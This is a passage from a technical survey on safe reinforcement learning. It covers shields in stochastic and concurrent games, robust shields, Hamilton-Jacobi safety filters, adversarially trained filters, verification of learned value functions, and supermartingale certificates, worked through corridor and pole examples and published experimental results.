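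The shield can also grow while the agent is in use, but only between runs. If it changed during a run at the fork, it would permit the fatal action on whichever side the run takes, and the agent would always crash.

One experiment compared several shields on a drone-delivery task with a crash limit of 0.2. The agent had learned to maximise reward without regard to safety.

| Shield | Crash probability | Choices left unchanged |
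|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | All |
| Safest actions only | 0 | 21% |
| Limit on the extra risk of each action | 0.240 | All |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 66% |
| Built between runs | 0.160 | 54% |
| Built from a log, without memory | 0.054 | 24% |

The limit on individual actions had no effect here. All three shields built from experience met the overall limit, but only the two with memory left the agent much more freedom than the strictest shield. Memory helped in this task because the shield could treat the same state differently depending on the risks the agent had already taken. In the slowest test, the shield handled about 700 decisions per second on one processor core.

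### Tempest and worst-case opponents

Tempest is a software tool that computes shields from probabilistic models. It had no reliable algorithm for games with opponents until 2026, when Pranger and Könighofer added one based on the upper and lower bounds of Eisentraut and colleagues.

Shields need upper bounds on risk because value iteration from below underestimates it. In the corridor, two updates starting from zero give "short" a risk of 0.2 instead of 0.25, so a program that stopped there would wrongly permit it at a threshold of 0.2. With the new algorithm, Tempest's risk values are valid against the worst opponent.

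Pranger and Könighofer write that the resulting shields enforce the chosen threshold whatever the environment does. If the threshold is positive, the risk of each permitted action stays within it, but the risk over a whole run can exceed it, as the corridor game shows.

Their experiment with an opponent used a threshold of zero, so it avoided this problem. An agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal without being caught by a second figure. The figure followed a fixed patrol route, but the shield accounted for any move the figure could make. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the figure. Without a shield, the agent's reward stayed low and the number of catches kept rising. These results are averages over five training runs.

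Könighofer and colleagues report a similar test with two drones. The shield again assumed that the second drone was trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never collided and learned much faster than the unshielded agent. This time the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after many crashes.

A shield can also be too strict to help learning. In another of their tests, wind could push a drone into a building. Shields that accepted a risk of 0.03 or 0.05 over the next 20 steps led to faster learning and higher rewards than no shield or a shield that accepted no risk, which forced the drone to take a long detour around the building.

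### Unknown probabilities as a second player

In the methods so far, the shield's designer knows every transition probability. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead learn a range for each probability from samples. They assume an adversary may pick any probabilities within these ranges. A shield that is safe against this adversary is therefore also safe for the true probabilities.

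The budget rule stays the same, except that the weighted average of the next budgets must be within the current budget for every set of probabilities the adversary could pick. The ranges are Clopper-Pearson intervals, chosen so that, with 95 per cent confidence, they all contain the true probabilities. This gives a PAC guarantee that, with 95 per cent confidence, the crash probability is within the limit both during and after training.

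Suppose the corridor agent has a limit of 0.3 and, for simplicity, never randomises. It knows that "block" returns it to s with probability 0.5, but it has to estimate the crash probabilities of "block" and "long", which are actually 0.2 and 0.1 respectively.

| Crash probabilities the shield uses | Most dangerous strategy it permits | True crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Block 0.2, long 0.1 | Short once, then long | 0.25 |
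| Block 0.15, long 0.05 | Always short | 0.4 |
| Block 0.15–0.25, long 0.05–0.15 | Always long | 0.1 |
| Block 0.19–0.21, long 0.09–0.11 | Short once, then long | 0.25 |

In the second row, both single estimates are only 0.05 too low, but this makes always-short look just acceptable when it isn't. The wide ranges in the third row keep the agent safe, but they also forbid a strategy that is in fact acceptable. As the ranges narrow, that strategy becomes available again.

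In the experiments, shields based on single estimates often broke the safety limit when there were few or moderately many samples, while the robust shields kept to it but earned less reward. With more samples, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield that used the true probabilities. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield could meet the limit. The safety rates came from batches of 15 test runs, which is enough to reveal frequent failures but too few to confirm a small crash probability, so the case for the robust shields rests mainly on the proof.

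Collecting the samples can itself be dangerous, because the method needs data on every action in every state of the safety model. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a simulator, with up to 20,000 samples for each state and action. The designer must also know either which transitions are possible or a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, for the same reason as in PAC learning.

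This kind of adversary is similar to an opponent in a turn-based game. In the corridor, we can treat the opponent's choice after "short" as a choice between two sets of probabilities, one for "block" and one for "wait". The robust budget rule then gives the same budget of 0.1 after a return to s. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave the extension to general stochastic games for future work.

### Opponents who move at the same time

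A table of permitted actions can fail completely in a concurrent game. Suppose the agent must leave a building by one of ten doors while the opponent secretly sets a trap at one of them. If the agent picks a door uniformly at random, it walks into the trap with probability 0.1. But the trap could be at any door, so choosing any single door has a worst-case risk of 1.

A shield with a threshold of 0.1 therefore rejects all ten doors. If it falls back on allowing the least risky actions, it allows every door, because they are all equally risky. An agent that always uses the third door then satisfies the shield, but an opponent who has noticed this is certain to catch it.

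The difficulty takes a different form with a single decision-maker. The *PROSH* paper gives an example in which one action has a cost of 1 and a reward of 1, another has neither, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. The best strategy chooses each action with probability 0.5, so a shield that blocks the costly action loses all of the reward. But the expected cost of this mix is the average of the two actions' costs, so it can't be below the lower of the two, whereas in a concurrent game a mix can be safer than every action in it.

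The shield therefore has to check the agent's probabilities rather than its chosen action. Let q(i, j, y) be the budget after the agent picks i, the opponent picks j and the play moves to y. If the current budget in state x is b, the agent's probabilities π(i) must satisfy

Σ π(i) Σ P(y | x, i, j) q(i, j, y) ≤ b for every opponent action j

where the sums run over i and y. The earlier proof still works because the expected budget cannot rise, whatever the opponent picks.

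In the hide-or-run game, running has a worst-case risk of 1, so a shield that judges single actions keeps the agent behind the hill forever. With a budget of 0.01, the new rule lets the agent run with probability 0.01 in each round. If the opponent throws the snowball, it hits with probability 0.01 and is otherwise gone. If the opponent keeps it, the agent either gets home or stays hidden with a budget of 0.01/0.99, slightly more than before. The agent can therefore keep trying in every round, and it gets home with probability at least 0.99.

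This kind of shield needs the agent's action probabilities before the agent draws its action, because a single action doesn't show whether the agent chose it at random or always chooses it. The draw also has to be unpredictable to the opponent, since an opponent who can predict it can respond as if the agent weren't randomizing.

### Separate rules for attacker and defender

A developer can use a solved game to compare designs before training any agent. Hsain and Almuhammadi do this in their network study by writing one requirement for the defender, which defines the bad states, and another for the attacker, which removes moves the attacker is assumed unable to make.

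In the main example, a network has five machines, including a database and its backup. The defender must never let both of these be compromised or destroyed at once, and must keep at least three machines running. The attacker may try to destroy a machine at most twice. Tracking the machines, the turn and both requirements takes 150,000 states.

Removing attacker moves can never shrink the defender's winning region, but removing defender moves can, because a state where it is the defender's turn joins the attractor once all the remaining moves lead there. The attacker's requirement must therefore be one that no defender move can break.

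The defender has a safe strategy in all five versions of the network, but the shielded defenders, which were trained against learning attackers, varied widely in the share of machines they kept clean.

| Network | Defender actions permitted | Machines kept clean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.8% | 53.9% |
| Many more links | 70.7% | 22.7% |
| No limit on destruction | 46.3% | 47.5% |
| Only two machines must keep running | 81.8% | 77.9% |
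| One shortcut link removed | 73.3% | 80.7% |

The winning regions of the networks with 22.7 and 80.7 per cent of machines clean differ by only 548 states. Extra links let an infection spread faster, while the defender can still treat only one machine per turn. The network still meets the safety requirement as long as the database and backup are not both affected and enough machines are running, so a shield keeps it "safe" in this sense even when most of it is infected.

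The table also shows that the number of actions the defender is permitted is a poor guide to its performance. Letting the attacker destroy machines without limit removes over a third of the defender's permitted actions but lowers the share of clean machines by only about six percentage points. The attacker can destroy only machines that it has already compromised, so destruction doesn't directly reduce the number of clean ones.

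The percentages of clean machines are less certain than the safety results because they depend on how well both sides learned. Against an attacker with no limit on destruction, the defender at first kept more than 75 per cent of machines clean, the best result of the five. This percentage fell below the original network's only after about 1,770 of the 3,000 training episodes, so stopping before then would have reversed the ranking of the two networks.

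### When the model is wrong

A shield can make an agent less safe if its model of the opponent is wrong. Jansen and colleagues modelled opponents by recording how often they made each move, then treating those moves as random. Suppose the opponent in the corridor is modelled this way after blocking on a quarter of visits. In that model, always-short crashes with probability about 0.087, compared with 0.1 for "long". A shield with a threshold of 0.09 would block "long" and force the agent to go short. If the opponent then starts blocking every time, the agent crashes with probability 0.4, and the shield prevents it from taking the safer route.

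A shield computed from the game avoids this error because it accounts for every opponent strategy in the model. It can't account for moves that the model leaves out. If the opponent could also push the agent straight into X from the corridor, the risk of "short" would be 1, but the shield would still use 0.25.

The shield also has to identify the current state correctly. Pranger and Könighofer's software relies on a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the safety model. If a vision system misclassifies a person as a shadow, the shield looks up the wrong state and may permit a dangerous action. Könighofer and her co-workers point out that a shield can keep an agent out of states marked "collision", but can't guarantee that a vision system classifies objects correctly.

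Writing the model takes considerable work. Tempest requires it to be written in a specialised language that few reinforcement learning researchers know. Pranger and Könighofer provide an automatic translation for a family of simple grid worlds, and this translation also ensures that the model matches the simulated environment. For other environments, the developer has to decide which details affect safety, and leaving out a relevant one invalidates the guarantee.

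Solving the model can also take a lot of computing resources. Tempest stores every state separately, which restricts it to small models. According to Könighofer and her co-workers, the most advanced shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states. But each additional drone or machine multiplies the number of states, as in the network game, so larger problems soon exceed that limit.

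Speeds and angles add more dimensions, and they vary continuously, so a table can store them only after rounding. If a developer rounds each of six quantities to one of 100 values, the table has a trillion states. Safety filters for continuous systems therefore often replace the table with a function that estimates how close the system is to unavoidable failure.

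## Learned safety filters for continuous systems

A safety filter for a continuous system has to recognise states from which failure is unavoidable, even if it hasn't happened yet. A pole balanced on a motor is a one-dimensional example. Let x be the pole's lean in degrees, positive to the right. In each step the lean doubles, the motor adds u and the wind adds d, so the next lean is 2x + u + d. The motor can choose any u from −3 to 3, and d can be anything from −1 to 1. The pole falls, and the play stops, once it leans more than 4 degrees either way.

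At a lean of 3 degrees, the pole is still 1 degree within the limit, but the wind can already make it fall in two steps. Even if the motor pushes back with full force, the wind can bring the lean to 6 − 3 + 1 = 4 degrees and then to 8 − 3 + 1 = 6.

### The Isaacs equation

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds such states by treating control as a game between a controller and a disturbance, which may stand for wind, errors in the model or a real opponent. Let g(x) be the present safety margin, which is negative in failure states. For the pole, g(x) = 4 − |x|. Let V(x) be the smallest margin over the whole future if the controller and the disturbance both play optimally. If f(x, u, d) is the next state, V satisfies the Isaacs equation:

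V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

The smallest margin is either the present one or the smallest from the next step onwards, so V(x) is the lower of the two.

| Lean | Present margin g | Guaranteed margin V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 |

The controller can keep the pole up forever exactly when V is at least 0, which here means a lean of at most 2. These states form the winning region for sure safety. To stay in this region, the motor has to keep 2x + u between −1 and 1 so that the wind cannot push the lean past 2. When the pole is upright, u can be anything from −1 to 1, but at a lean of 2 it must be −3.

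The order of max and min determines which player sees the other's move before choosing its own. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the disturbance has the advantage here, because it can react to the control within the same step. With the opposite order, the motor could cancel each gust exactly, and V would be 4 for an upright pole. A filter built on that value would rely on information the controller doesn't have.

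If both sides move at once, max-min is still the correct order for sure safety, because the controller can't rule out the worst reply. But max-min doesn't account for the benefit of randomising, so all ten doors in the earlier trap example would count as failures.

Much of the work on these filters also treats chance as a worst-case disturbance, as the attractor computation for the corridor game did. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this can make controllers too cautious. They also describe a probabilistic alternative that replaces the worst case with an average and the margin with a signal that is 1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere. The solution is the lowest achievable probability of failure, the quantity called risk in discrete shielding.

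The worst-case version needs no probabilities, but its guarantee fails if a disturbance exceeds the assumed limit. For example, a single gust of 1.5 can push the pole from a lean of 2 to 2.5, and after that ordinary wind can bring it down.

### Why learning replaces the grid, and what it loses

The standard way to solve the Isaacs equation is to store V on a grid of states and update it by repeated substitution. Ganai and colleagues report that engineers have used this method in practice for systems with at most six dimensions, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The four-legged robot that Oh and colleagues simulated has 36 state dimensions, so a grid with only two values per dimension would have about 69 billion points.

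A neural network can represent V without a grid, and a reinforcement learning agent can train it on simulated steps. But the Isaacs equation doesn't have a unique solution. A function equal to −100 everywhere also satisfies it for the pole, as long as every margin is above −100. Researchers therefore often train on a discounted version:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

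The contraction argument from the proof of Shapley's theorem applies to this version, so it has exactly one solution and repeated substitution converges to it.

The discount also changes the answer because it gives distant failures less weight. At a lean of 2.01, the wind can bring the pole down within eight steps. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value there is still about +0.23, so a filter that relied on its sign would classify the state as safe. With γ = 0.99, the value is about −1.7, which has the correct sign. In *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude that a function learned this way does not meet the definition of a safety filter, even before counting the network's errors.

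Those errors can be very large. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier reinforcement learning method on a simulated drone with 13 state dimensions that had to fly through a gate. The learned value function classified about 68 per cent of states as safe, but the controller trained with it failed from every state they sampled. They attribute such failures to the value function, controller and adversary all changing at once, with each learning from the others' errors.

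Their own method trains on short time windows, working backwards from the end of play, and freezes what it has learned for each window before moving to the earlier one. To find the best action in a state, it tries the highest and lowest settings of each control and compares the resulting values. It classified only 3.7 per cent of the drone's states as safe, mostly because a drone in a random state is usually already falling too fast to save. A statistical test confirmed nearly all of that region, with a failure rate of at most 1 per cent among its states. The drone's equations contain no disturbance, so this result does not cover safety against an opponent.

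Feng and colleagues also tried a four-dimensional game in which a vehicle avoids a person who is trying to collide with it. In 20,000 test runs, their function wrongly predicted safety 206 times, compared with 1,569 times for a grid solver. A grid solver's answer is approximate even when the problem is small enough for it to handle.

### Training a filter against an adversary

Oh and colleagues train three networks together. A critic estimates Q(x, u, d), the guaranteed margin after the controller picks u and the disturbance picks d. The controller's policy picks u to raise this estimate, and the disturbance's policy sees u and picks d to lower it. The disturbance's policy learns faster, so that it stays close to its best reply as the controller changes. The filter can then use the controller's policy as a fallback when the robot's task policy proposes a dangerous action.

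After this training, the disturbance can counter the fallback but may counter other actions poorly. The filter has to evaluate any action the task policy proposes, so Oh and colleagues train the disturbance further against controllers from many different training runs.

The simplest filter permits the task action if the worst next state still has V of at least 0, and otherwise switches to the fallback. This is safe if V is exact, but the filter intervenes only at the last moment. Suppose the task policy selects u = 1 when the pole is upright. The filter permits it because the lean can't exceed 2. If the wind pushes the pole to 2, only full force in the other direction can prevent failure, and a small error in V is enough to cause it.

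Oh and colleagues instead limit how much of the guaranteed margin a single step may use up. Their filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

where β(V) is never more than V and is positive whenever V is. For example, β(V) = 0.9V requires each step to keep at least nine tenths of the margin. For the upright pole, V must then stay above 2.7, so the lean may not exceed 1.3 and the filter reduces u from 1 to 0.3. With exact values, the filter always has a permitted action, because the fallback preserves all of V. And since V can't fall from above zero to below it, the system stays safe forever.

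Both filters were tested on the simulated four-legged robot while a trained adversary pushed its body with a force of up to 50 newtons. Over 50 runs, the robot stayed safe in 16 per cent without a filter, 38 per cent with the switching filter and 100 per cent with the new filter. The switching filter also kept alternating between the task policy and the fallback, so the robot made little progress.

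Fifty successes put the failure rate below about 6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only against this adversary. The theorem about the learned filter assumes that no small change to the adversary's network would make it more harmful, and it covers only adversaries close to the trained one. A very different way of pushing the robot could be more harmful. Oh and colleagues state that the learned filter does not inherit the guarantees of the exact solution, and suggest verifying it afterwards.

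### Safety to Competence

A filter that overrides a competing robot may keep it safe but make it lose the match. Wu and colleagues address this with Safety to Competence, a training method published in September 2026. They tested it on a touchdown game in which two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field and each tries to reach the other's line first.

They model the contest as a safety-critical Markov game, a stochastic game in which a player loses immediately if it violates its safety requirement. Each robot has two safety margins. One is its distance from a fall or the field boundary, and the other depends on its distance from the opponent. If both robots violate their requirements at once, as in a collision, a rule must assign fault to exactly one of them. In the touchdown game, the robot that was closing in faster is at fault. Every violation then produces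 one winner and one loser, so the game is zero-sum and has a value.

An action is safe if it is sure to keep the robot in its winning region. A perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces all others with safe ones. Wu and colleagues prove a theorem about the game in which both players start in their winning regions and act through perfect filters. If two policies are an equilibrium of this filtered game, their filtered versions are an equilibrium of the original game restricted to safe policies. Neither player is then exploitable, meaning that no safe opponent can hold it below the game's value.

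To prove this, suppose a player could do better in the restricted game by switching to another safe policy. A perfect filter would pass all of that policy's actions unchanged, so the player could have made the same switch in the filtered game and gained just as much. This contradicts the assumption that the players' policies were in equilibrium in the filtered game.

Training has two stages. In the first, an adversary trained to cause failures helps produce a safety critic and a fallback policy, which together form a filter of the kind Oh and colleagues developed. In the second, both robots learn to win while the filter corrects their actions. Each robot gets a reward of 1 for a touchdown and −1 if its opponent scores, plus a temporary reward for walking well. In about a third of the simulations, the opponent is an earlier version of one of the policies, which discourages tactics that work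 against only one rival. The task policy receives no description of the filter and learns about it only through its effects. The robot keeps the same filter after training.

Wu and colleagues compared the result with four common methods. One ends a training run at each violation, another subtracts a penalty from the reward, and the other two limit the expected number of violations, using either Constrained Policy Optimization or an adaptive penalty. They also tested each method with the filter added only after training, for a total of eight baselines. In a second version of the game, one robot attacks and the other defends until time runs out.

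| Method | Wins, touchdown race | Safe runs, touchdown race | Wins, attack and defence | Safe runs, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to Competence | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Reward penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 37.6% | 65.3% | 22.3% | 46.9% |
| Adaptive price | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
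| Early termination, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Reward penalty, filter added later | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization, filter added later | 40.5% | 84.3% | 30.6% | 71.4% |
| Adaptive price, filter added later | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

Each row averages 31,200 simulated games per version. In the touchdown race, Safety to Competence also had the highest Elo rating, which is computed from the results of all the matches. Its rating was 139 and the runner-up's was 37, so it would be expected to take about 64 per cent of the points in a match between the two.

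Adding the filter after training made the baselines safer in the race but barely changed how often they won. In attack and defence, it lowered the win rate of three of the four baselines. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had never learned to work with a filter, so they kept proposing unsafe actions that the filter interrupted. Training with the filter is therefore essential to the method.

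The tests against a human were much smaller, with ten rounds in each role. As attacker, the Safety to Competence robot scored seven times and stayed safe in eight rounds, compared with five and six for the best baseline, early termination. As defender, it stopped the human seven times and stayed safe in nine rounds, compared with six and eight. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The defender trained with Constrained Policy Optimization was safe in all ten rounds but never stopped the human.

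### Imperfect filters and reckless opponents

The learned filter makes errors. The robot broke a safety rule in about a tenth of its simulated games, whereas a perfect filter would have prevented every violation from a safe start. Wu and colleagues do not establish how exploitable a policy can become when its filter makes errors. The theorem also requires an equilibrium, and training is not guaranteed to have found one.

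The restriction to safe opponents matters even with a perfect filter. Suppose two robots reach a narrow gap together, and each can go or yield. If only one goes, it wins. If both yield, they draw. If both go, they collide, and each is equally likely to be at fault and lose. Going is unsafe for both, so two filtered robots always yield. Neither has another safe action to switch to, so each has zero exploitability in the restricted game.

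An opponent without a filter can go, and it beats the yielding robot every time. In the full game, the robot could have guaranteed an even result by going as well. The yielding robot's exploitability in that game is 1, the largest possible. Punishing violations doesn't deter this opponent, which commits none as long as the other robot yields.

The experiments are somewhat reassuring on this point, because four of the eight baselines had no filter. In the touchdown race, Wu and colleagues estimated each method's exploitability as the wins minus losses per game of the strongest opponent in their pool of nine methods. This was 0.11 against Safety to Competence and between 0.54 and 0.75 against the baselines. But they did not train an attacker against the finished policy, which is how researchers exposed KataGo's weaknesses. The 0.11 is therefore an estimate of a lower bound, and a dedicated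 attacker might do much better.

### Verifying what the network has learned

One way to verify a learned value function is to prove a limit on its error. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, do this for plays of fixed length T in continuous time. They measure how far the network is from satisfying the continuous-time form of the Isaacs equation. If this error is at most ε₂ at every state and time, and the network's error at the end of the play is at most ε₁, then at time t the learned value is within

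ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)

of the true one. A filter can subtract this bound from the learned value and treat a state as safe only if the result is still positive. The bound grows with the length of the play, so it gives no guarantee for an unlimited future.

Solanki and colleagues use a solver to search the whole continuous range for a state and time where the network's error is too large, because checking sample points can't establish that the error is small everywhere. If the solver proves that no such point exists, the bound holds. If it finds one, they train the network further, taking a tenth of the samples from near that point, and search again.

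The demonstration used a point moving along a line with adjustable acceleration. This system has two state dimensions, position and speed, and no opponent. The network had 16 neurons.

| Error bound | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,367 s | Proved |
| 0.27 | 22 s | Counterexample |
| 0.27, after more training | 2,735 s | Proved |
| 0.243 | 5,537 s | Proved |
| 0.2187 | 237 s | Counterexample, and more training did not help |

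The solver took about two and three-quarter hours in total for this tiny system. Finding a counterexample was much quicker than proving that none exists.

A filter can also be safe when its value function is far from the true one, as long as the region it classifies as safe contains no failure states and the controller can keep the system in that region from every state inside it. For the pole, any region from −c to c with c between 1 and 2 meets both conditions. A smaller region that meets them makes the filter more cautious but no less safe.

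Li and colleagues check these two conditions for a function Q(x, u) that rates actions directly. For every state and action rated safe, the present state must be acceptable and the next state must also have an action rated safe. A second network proposes that next action, and an optimisation solver searches for a case where the proposal fails. The check uses a model of the system, but the filter needs none while it runs because Q rates actions directly.

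Repeated correction tends to shrink the region until nothing is left. With an ordinary network, the verified region was empty on all four test systems, which had no disturbance and whose states and actions together have three to six dimensions. Li and colleagues avoided this by processing the state and the action in separate branches and multiplying the results, which matches how an action's effect on safety depends on the state. Their verified regions on the same systems had sizes between 0.47 and 0.69, though the one for the moving point was still smaller than the true region.

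Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, speed up the cycle of counterexamples and retraining. A 2025 method looks for one violation at a time near points it has already examined, so it may miss violations elsewhere. Clement and colleagues instead train a set of decision trees to divide the state space into boxes and find those where the conditions fail, then draw many counterexamples from each. The boxes only guide training, and a solver still has to prove the final result.

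In the following table, the certified share is the proportion of truly safe states that the final region contains. The total times include training.

| System and state dimensions | Certified share, earlier method | Certified share, new method | Total time, earlier method | Total time, new method | Final proof, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s | 2.6 s |
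| Wheeled robot, 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s | 52 s |
| Small racing car, 4 | None | 61.6% | Over 9,000 s | 1,729 s | 9 s |
| Pole on a cart, 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s | 5 s |
| Robot arm, 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s | 70 s |

These proofs are much faster than those of Solanki and colleagues, partly because they establish less. They show that one fixed backup controller keeps the system in the region, but they do not bound the distance from the true value. They also apply to a neural network's model of how the system moves under that controller. The filter's safety theorem assumes this model is exact throughout the region.

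Clement and colleagues then tested the racing car in a more realistic simulator, with steering delays and disturbances that the verified model leaves out. The ordinary controller collided in all five runs and the backup controller in four, while the filtered car completed all five without a collision. The filter, which brakes if the car leaves the certified region, intervened about 58 per cent of the time. With only five runs, the filtered car's true collision rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. The backup controller's four collisions show that the proof about it doesn't cover these conditions.

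None of these worked examples includes an opponent, although Solanki and colleagues' theorem allows one. Adding an opponent is simple in principle when the backup controller is fixed, because only the opponent still has choices. The solver would look for a state in the region and an opponent action that together lead out of it. But every dimension of the opponent's action enlarges the search. In the touchdown game, the search would cover 62 observed quantities and the other robot's 12 joint commands, while the largest system that Clement and colleagues certified has six state dimensions.

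## Certificates that prove a strategy safe

A certificate lets someone confirm that a strategy is safe without repeating, or even trusting, the computation that produced it. It is a function that assigns a number to every state and must meet conditions that each involve a single step. If all the conditions hold, the strategy has the certified property over the whole play. The value functions that Li et al. and Clement et al. verified for continuous systems are certificates for systems without chance. In systems with chance, the number may rise on some steps, as long as it doesn't rise on average.

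### Three inequalities for the corridor

For an agent that always goes long, let c(s) = 0.1, c(a) = 0.25, c(G) = 0 and c(X) = 1. We have to check that the expected next value of c never exceeds its current value.

| State and action | Expected next value of c | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| s, long | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a, block | 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a, wait | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.25 |

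G and X are final, so c stays the same there. The expected value of c thus never rises. By the argument used for a shield's risk budget, the agent therefore crashes with probability at most 0.1 from s and at most 0.25 from a.

This covers every opponent. If the opponent randomises, the expected next value is an average of the rows for "block" and "wait", so it is still at most 0.25. Memory doesn't help the opponent, because the rows hold on every visit, whatever happened before.

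A false claim can't pass this check. Suppose someone claims that always-short crashes with probability at most 0.3. With c(s) = 0.3, the move to a requires c(a) to be at most 0.3, but the condition for "block" requires c(a) to be at least 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. The smallest c(s) that works is 0.4, the true worst-case crash probability.

Finding the certificate's numbers requires solving the game, but a program can check them by computing one weighted sum per action. It can compute the sums in any order and without iterating, so several computers can share the work. Baier and colleagues connect this to certifying algorithms, which return easily checked evidence along with their answers.

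Because the conditions are local, part of a certificate can remain valid when the game changes. *VeRecycle* (2025) develops this idea for continuous systems. In the corridor, suppose "block" becomes more dangerous, leading to X with probability 0.3 and to G with probability 0.2. Then c(a) must rise to 0.35, but the condition at s doesn't involve c(a), so the bound of 0.1 still holds.

### From avoiding X to reaching G

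The values of c during a play form a supermartingale. Ville's inequality, which earlier gave valid confidence sequences, implies that a nonnegative supermartingale starting at v reaches a level λ with probability at most v/λ. For the corridor, v is 0.1 and λ is 1, so c reaches 1 with probability at most 0.1.

This argument doesn't prove that the agent ever reaches G. For example, an agent that always chooses "stay" at s has a safety certificate with c(s) = 0. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) compares three kinds of certificate.

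| Certificate | What it proves | Expected change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic barrier function | The play avoids the unsafe states with probability at least p | No rise |
| Ranking supermartingale | The play reaches the target with probability 1 | A fall of at least ε until it reaches the target |
| Reach-avoid supermartingale | The play reaches the target without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p | A fall of at least ε until it reaches the target or a high level |

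The third kind comes from Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*. A function V has to meet four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- For some fixed ε above zero, the expected next value of V is at least ε below its present value in every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p).

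For always-long and p = 0.88, the level 1/(1 − p) is about 8.33. The values V(G) = 0, V(s) = 1, V(a) = 2.4 and V(X) = 9 meet the conditions with ε = 0.1, because the expected next value is 0.9 after "long", 2.3 after "block" and 0.4 after "wait". By Ville's inequality, a play from s reaches this level with probability at most 0.12. V starts at 1, never goes below zero and falls by at least 0.1 per step on average, so it can keep falling for at most 10 steps on average. Every play that stays below the level therefore reaches G, and the agent succeeds with probability at least 0.88.

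The same method works for every p below 0.9, but not for 0.9 itself, because V could not then decrease at s. To prove 0.9 exactly, we can combine c with a separate proof that the play ends with probability 1.

Checking a certificate can also be much faster than solving the game. When "creep" reached G with probability 0.0001 per step, value iteration needed about 69,000 updates to get close to the answer. With V(s) = 1 and V(G) = 0, the expected next value at s is 0.9999. This is less than V(s), and that single comparison is enough to prove that an agent that keeps creeping reaches G with probability 1.

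Neustroev (2026), in *The Treachery of Certificates*, warns against confusing the function V with the random process used in the proof. The fourth condition stops applying once the play reaches the target, so Žikelić and his co-workers use a modified process in their proof that stays at 0 from then on. Suppose that G is no longer final and the agent always falls into X one step after reaching G. The same V still proves that the agent reaches G before X with probability at least 0.88. Someone who treated V as a supermartingale over the whole play would conclude that the agent crashes with probability at most 0.12, when it is certain to crash.

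### Training a policy and a certificate together

A continuous system has infinitely many states, so no table can list V's value at every state. Žikelić and colleagues therefore represent both the policy and V as neural networks and find them by alternating between a learner and a verifier.

Ordinary reinforcement learning first produces a reasonable initial policy, using a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in unsafe states. The learner then trains V and adjusts the policy. Its loss function measures how much V violates the conditions at a set of sample states, and estimates the expected value of V at the next state by averaging over sampled noise. An extra term penalises networks whose outputs change steeply, because these are harder to verify.

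A loss of zero proves nothing about the states between the samples. The verifier closes these gaps with Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most Ld. The verifier lays a grid over the states so that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, and checks at each relevant grid point x that

E[V(next state)] < V(x) − τK, where K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1)

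Here L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the system's dynamics and the policy. If the state moves by τ, the action changes by at most L_π τ, so the next state moves by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ and V at the next state changes by at most L_V L_f (L_π + 1)τ. V(x) changes by at most L_V τ, and these two bounds add up to τK. The fourth condition therefore holds within τ of every grid point that passes.

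No known formula gives the average of a neural network's output over random noise, so the verifier must also bound this expected value. It splits the range of the noise into small cells and uses bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for each quantity through the layers of the network. It then weights the upper limit for each cell by the cell's probability. The verifier also uses bound propagation to check the conditions on starting and unsafe states.

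If a check fails, the verifier adds the states where it failed to the learner's samples, refines the grid and starts another round. If time runs out, the answer is "unknown", because failing to find a certificate doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe.

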